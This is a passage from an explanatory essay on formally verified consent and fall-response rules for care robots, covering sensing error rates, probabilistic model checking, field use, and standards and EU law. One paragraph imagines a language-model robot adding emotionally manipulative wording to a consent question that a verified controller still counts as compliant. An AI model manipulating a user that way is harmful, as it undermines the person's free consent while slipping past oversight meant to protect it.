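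The SLEEC researchers have also not yet done everything this reply describes. The people affected by rules can challenge them only if they can see them, and the experts behind the dressing-robot rules included no one taking part as a carer or a user of care. Tronto's idea of responsiveness would put those people at the centre of the process, which the SLEEC researchers recommend but have seldom done. Calinescu and colleagues also give no example of their process leading to a decision not to build a robot. A company that has already paid for a prototype has a strong reason to add another "unless" clause to the rules rather than abandon the robot.

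## What is lost between a verified design and a real home or care home?

Suppose the people affected by ALMI's revised fall rule, R3', have debated and accepted it, and a model checker has proved that the robot's design conforms to it. The rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of a fall, or to hold off for at least a minute if the user responds but doesn't agree. The proof holds without exception, but only for events and values in the model. Whether a real user gets help in time, or has a refusal respected, also depends on whether the model's assumptions are true.

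### From the fall to the call

The rule applies only once the event `HumanOnFloor` occurs. If a user falls behind a closed bathroom door, where the robot has no camera, the event never occurs, so the robot does nothing and still conforms to R3'.

After detecting a fall, the software reads `humanAssents`. In the model, this value is available immediately, but a real robot may have to drive in from the next room, ask a question and wait for a reply. An engineer has to decide what the program does while it waits, and the proof covers that decision only if the model includes it. The robot must then interpret the reply correctly, and the program must behave as the model does.

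The call itself can also fail. If `CallEmergencySupport` marks the moment the robot starts dialling, a robot with no phone signal can satisfy R3' without reaching anyone. The dressing robot's model is better here because it has separate events for starting and completing a call.

The example below uses invented numbers to show how these assumptions combine. It starts with 1,000 falls in which the user either agrees to a call or is unconscious. Each success rate applies only to the falls that passed every earlier step, so the calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent.

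| Step | What has to go right | Invented success rate | Falls still on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The fall produces the event `HumanOnFloor` | 90% | 900 |
| Availability | The robot has a reading of the user's response in time | 97% | 873 |
| Accuracy | The robot doesn't mistake agreement or silence for a refusal | 95% | 829 |
| Software | The program behaves as the model does | 99% | 821 |
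| Connection | The call goes through within four minutes | 98% | 805 |

The overall rate is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 80.5%. If a robot never calls later once it has heard a refusal, 195 of the 1,000 users get no call in time, even though every step works at least 90% of the time and the verified design never breaks its rule. Making the software match the model perfectly would help only eight more people, while raising the detection rate to 95% would help about 45.

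The same errors affect users who refuse. Out of 1,000 such falls, the robot gets a reading in 873. Suppose that in 5% of these it mistakes the refusal for agreement or silence. R3' requires a call in both cases, so after the last two steps about 42 people get a call they had refused. The robot makes no call in the 100 falls it doesn't detect. Anyone who judged it by its call log would count these as respected refusals, although nobody asked the user.

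False alarms are another problem. Suppose a user falls twice a year and the detector wrongly reports a fall once a week. For every real fall, the robot asks "Are you okay?" about 26 times when nothing has happened, and the user may well stop answering. R3' treats silence as a sign that the user can't respond. If the user ignores one false alarm in ten, the robot places about five needless emergency calls a year. The manufacturer could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more real falls.

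### Falls, speech and distress

Researchers often test fall detectors on healthy volunteers who fall on purpose, and real falls can be harder to recognise. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls by patients at high risk of falling. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average, and the best detected 83%. Over a day of monitoring three patients, the number of false alarms ranged from 3 to 85, depending on the algorithm. The figures come from worn motion sensors more than a decade old and don't describe a modern system that combines a smartwatch with cameras, but they show why a demonstration with a simulated fall, like ALMI's, is weak evidence about detection in daily life.

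Speech recognition has improved greatly, but it can still produce words that nobody said, which matters for R3'. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper system on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and this happened more often with speakers who paused for longer. A recogniser that turns silence into words could make an unconscious user seem responsive. Unless the invented words sounded like a yes, R3' would then forbid the call for a minute and never require one. Newer systems may make this mistake less often, so a developer would need to test the robot's own system with recordings of people who are hurt, groaning or silent.

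A good average can also hide a group of users whom the robot serves badly. If the robot correctly interprets 99% of the answers from nine users in ten, but only 60% of those from the tenth, the average is still about 95%. The tenth user might be someone who has impaired speech after a stroke and who may also be more likely to fall.

Distress is harder to measure than either, because the robot has to infer it from signs such as facial expressions. A 2019 study by Taati and colleagues found that existing facial analysis software located facial features less accurately in older people with dementia than in those without. If a dressing robot overestimates an undressed user's distress, it will open the curtains and expose them to the street, and if it underestimates their distress, it will refuse a request that the curtain rule says it should grant. Someone also has to decide where "high" distress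 begins, and a proof that uses the labels low, medium and high is valid wherever they set that threshold.

### Adding probabilities to the model

Engineers can include some of these errors in the model. Ordinary model checking determines whether a failure is possible, and with an imperfect sensor it always is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step, so engineers can calculate how likely the failure is.

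The ALMI team has used this method to plan the robot's movements. Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, describe an early version that they tested only in simulation. Their model of a five-room home has 30 locations, with connections between neighbouring ones. Each connection has a length and a level of risk, which stands for three probabilities: the robot gets across (Ps), it stays where it is for now (Pr), or it fails completely and the mission ends (Pf). Because the robot can try again after a temporary failure, its chance of eventually getting across is:

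```
Ps + Pr·Ps + Pr²·Ps + … = Ps / (1 − Pr)
```

With invented values of 0.90 for Ps, 0.08 for Pr and 0.02 for Pf, this comes to about 0.978. A route with three such connections would succeed about 94% of the time.

The planner finds the shortest route and the route that seems safest. It then uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate each route's chance of success, and the robot takes the route with the higher chance. The planner also predicts where the user is going and raises the risk on any connection that the user's path shares with the robot's. In one example, this reduced the planned route's chance of success from 97% to 40%, so the robot took a different route with about a 96% chance of success.

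To test the planner, Hamilton and colleagues simulated a patrol with seven stops and a fixed end point. They varied how unpredictably the simulated person moved, from 0 (fully predictable) to 1, in 11 steps with 25,000 runs each:

| Unpredictability | Missions completed | Missions in which the robot asked the person to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 51% |
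| 0.8 | 89.2% | 39% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 24% |

The robot failed more than 60 times as often when the person was fully unpredictable as when they were fully predictable. A proof that assumed a predictable user would therefore greatly overstate the robot's reliability in many homes. Some of the failures came from caution, because the robot moved only if its chance of success was at least 90%, and a mission failed if it waited for ten steps in a row. Waiting keeps the robot from bumping into anyone, but it does little to help a person lying in the next room.

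In about half of the missions (last column), the robot asked the user to get out of its way, even though the purpose of the patrol was to check on that frail user. Hamilton and colleagues assume that the person cooperates and takes the shortest route to a safe spot. Someone who has fallen can't do this, and someone with a bad hip may not want to get up for a robot. None of ALMI's three sample rules limits how often the robot may ask.

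The full study, *Adaptive Planning for Assistive-care Robotic Missions* (2026), added tests with a real TIAGo robot in a home-like setting. According to Stefanakos, the robot moved between rooms, fetched objects and changed its route when it predicted a conflict with a person. It also operated safely when the person didn't behave as predicted, because its onboard sensors prevented collisions. Using sensors as a backup to the plan is sensible, but there is no equivalent for consent, because the robot has no second sensor to detect that it has misjudged what someone wants.

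A team could apply the same method to the fall rule and replace "the robot always calls in time" with "the robot calls in time after at least 80% of falls". PRISM would also show which step was worth improving. The property would need a deadline, because the planner's calculation counts a late arrival as a success.

Finding probabilities that fit a particular home is harder. Even if a robot detected ten real falls out of ten, the true rate of missed falls could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Most homes will never have enough falls to narrow this estimate, so developers would have to pool data from many users, and the pooled rate can be wrong for any one of them.

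### Robots in daily use

Most robots in care homes do much less than ALMI or the dressing robot. Euronews' *Cuando el cuidador es un robot* (2026) reports that social robots have become part of daily life in some German homes, where they chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine. The Austrian magazine trend describes a trial of 22 Lovots in Danish and Swedish care facilities that began in August 2025. A Lovot is a small wheeled companion robot that hums and recognises faces but can't fetch a glass of water. The consultant who runs the trial, and so is not a neutral source, says staff keep telling him they won't give their Lovots back.

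Robots that touch people are at an earlier stage. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that a Cornell University researcher presented a study at a forum in Seoul in October 2026 that placed a feeding robot in a home for a month. This is much closer to daily life than a laboratory trial, but the article mentions no verified rules.

Noise in care homes is a problem for any rule that depends on spoken assent. Bob Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who has observed how people interact with care robots, told the magazine ICT&health that background noise often drowns out talking robots where residents live in groups. He said cuddly robots hold people's attention better there, while talking robots work better in private homes. He suggests using the robot in the resident's own room. That would make `humanAssents` more reliable for planned tasks such as dressing, but it would not help when someone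 falls in a corridor or dining room.

A shared room creates another difficulty, because `humanAssents` doesn't specify which human. If one of two residents falls and the other calls out, "Leave him, he's fine," the robot has to work out who spoke and whose answer counts. A visiting grandchild who lies on the carpet to play may trigger `HumanOnFloor`, and a visiting friend who falls has never told anyone what the robot should do. A design model with one user contains none of these situations, so a proof about that model doesn't cover them.

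The people who would use the robots also want help where sensing is most intrusive. The Korea Daily reports a Kyung Hee University survey of 104 people aged 65 or over. The most popular use was a safety check while using the bathroom or bathing, which 33% wanted. A camera could detect falls there only by watching people undressed. Of those surveyed, 32% worried about a robot touching their body, and 30% feared that fewer people would visit them. The survey is small, but it covers people whom most of the SLEEC studies left out.

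A robot also has to stay in use. Researchers at TU Wien told the magazine trend that in Austria robots arrive for a trial and end up in a cupboard when the project money runs out. One Vienna care home had used Paro, a robot seal, successfully and still put it into storage. Astrid Weiss, who leads the university's work on human-computer interaction, says a home needs training and someone who stays after the project ends. That person would also have to keep the robot's consent rules up to date, for example by recording that a resident now refuses emergency calls.

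Staff may soon give up on a robot. James Wright, an anthropologist who studied a Japanese care home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), saw staff stop using a lifting robot within days because it was cumbersome and took time away from residents. When a humanoid robot led exercises, residents took part only after a member of staff stood beside it and joined in. Both cases suggest that a care home will use a robot only if it fits the staff's routine. If a fall alarm keeps going off during floor exercises, someone will probably switch it off and may forget to switch it on again.

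None of the published evaluations of the three robots tested verified consent rules with care recipients in daily use, so they don't show how the rules work under these conditions. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked a design model, the ALMI trials concerned movement, and the demonstration on ARI covered one rule without its time limits. A useful study would compare the refusals the robot recorded each day with the user's account that evening of whether it did as they wished. It would also reveal refusals the robot failed to detect.

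### Robots that learn

A proof about a design also needs a design that an engineer can write down. A robot that acts on the output of a trained neural network has no diagram of states and arrows for FDR to search. Its behaviour depends on an enormous number of values set in training, and its input may be a camera image instead of ten yes-or-no readings. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible black-and-white images, so a model checker can't try them all.

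Calinescu and colleagues propose training the robot on examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls handled with and without the user's agreement. This should make violations less common, but it can't replace a proof, because the robot will meet falls unlike any in its training data.

Keeping the learned part outside the proof is more promising. A language model might suggest the robot's next action, and a small conventional controller would decide whether to allow it, as a runtime enforcer does. An engineer can draw and verify that controller. The developer can replace the language model without repeating the proof, but someone has to measure the error rates again because the new model may interpret users differently.

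This arrangement works well for an action with a clear name, such as calling for help, but less well for conversation. Suppose a rule allows the robot to ask for agreement once. A scripted robot says, "Shall I call someone?" A language model might add that the user's daughter would be terribly worried if she knew. The controller registers one `AskForAssent` event in both cases, so both robots obey the rule. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, warns in the magazine *trend* that people form deep relationships through language and that a speaker can use it to influence them in many ways. Developers could give the robot a fixed wording for every question about consent and let the language model handle only small talk, but an hour of friendly small talk can still affect the user's answer.

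Language models could also reduce some of the losses. A model could easily recognise "ring my daughter instead" as an answer other than yes or no, and the controller could act on it if the rules had an event for ringing the daughter. The rules would then be closer to what the user wanted, and an engineer could still verify what the robot does with each kind of answer.

A proof about a robot's software doesn't cover the decisions of a human who operates it remotely. A user who has agreed to let a robot help with a coat may also not have agreed to let a remote operator, who is a stranger, look around the bedroom. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025 and notes that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote operator.

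### Safety standards

No safety standard or EU product law requires a manufacturer to formally prove that a care robot respects consent. A manufacturer could submit such a proof as evidence, but the rules deal mainly with physical safety and product risk.

The main international standard for these robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It mainly addresses hazards in caring for people, and it excludes medical devices, which could leave out a rehabilitation robot. A robot that leaves the curtains open while it undresses someone is much less clearly a hazard in this sense than one that crushes a user's hand.

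In June 2026 a replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its final approval phase. It covers professional as well as personal robots and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) criticises the draft. Its author, Jae-Seong Lee, a policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, says the draft deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. If he is right, two manufacturers could follow the standard and still sell fall detectors with very different error rates.

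Research on robot safety has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions.

Calinescu and colleagues cite two voluntary standards that come closer to the SLEEC approach. BS 8611 is a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. Both could lead a team to write a rule about refusals, though neither requires a formal proof.

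A consent rule such as "stop dressing within five seconds if the user objects" depends on the robot being able to stop safely. A humanoid robot that has to keep its balance may fall when it loses power, possibly onto the person it was dressing. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that an ISO group is writing a standard for robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1, and hopes to publish it around May 2028. The standard is for industrial robots, so it won't resolve this problem in homes.

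### EU law in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Until then, a manufacturer who sells a care robot as a machine follows the Directive.

The EU's AI Act originally listed machinery among the products that would have to meet its full requirements for high-risk AI. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved machinery to a second list of products, to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that the protection is meant to move to machinery law. The European Commission must add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation. Duties for AI in products such as machinery begin on 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's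 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Those requirements would address some of the weak steps between a person's fall and the call for help. The AI Act's version covers risk management, the quality of training data, human oversight and accuracy, and requires providers to state how accurate their systems are. For someone who has fallen, a published detection rate could be more useful than a proof about the control software. But EUROGIP (2026), a French body for occupational risk prevention, points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. No harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, and its general health and safety requirements will apply in the meantime.

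Under the amended AI Act text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), part of a product counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for things like convenience or user assistance doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous. ALMI's fall detector would probably count, and its cooking instructions probably wouldn't. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment.

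The recogniser that decides whether the user has assented is a harder case. If it mistakes "yes" for "no", an injured person may stay on the floor, which plainly endangers their health. If it mistakes "no" for "yes", the robot overrides the user's decision, but the user is probably safe. The definition of a safety component covers the first error much more clearly than the second, which is the one that violates consent.

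According to the National Law Review, since 2 August 2026 organisations have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and when a system is recognising their emotions. A dressing robot that estimates distress to decide about the curtains would probably require such a notice, though on a literal reading of the amended Act, high-risk AI in machinery is exempt. Users wouldn't learn from the notice how often the robot misjudges their feelings.

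The UK has no equivalent set of rules for home care robots. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a July 2025 report that called on the government to introduce tailored regulation for robots that help older and disabled people at home. EU machinery law does apply in Northern Ireland, so the same model of care robot could face different requirements in Belfast and York.
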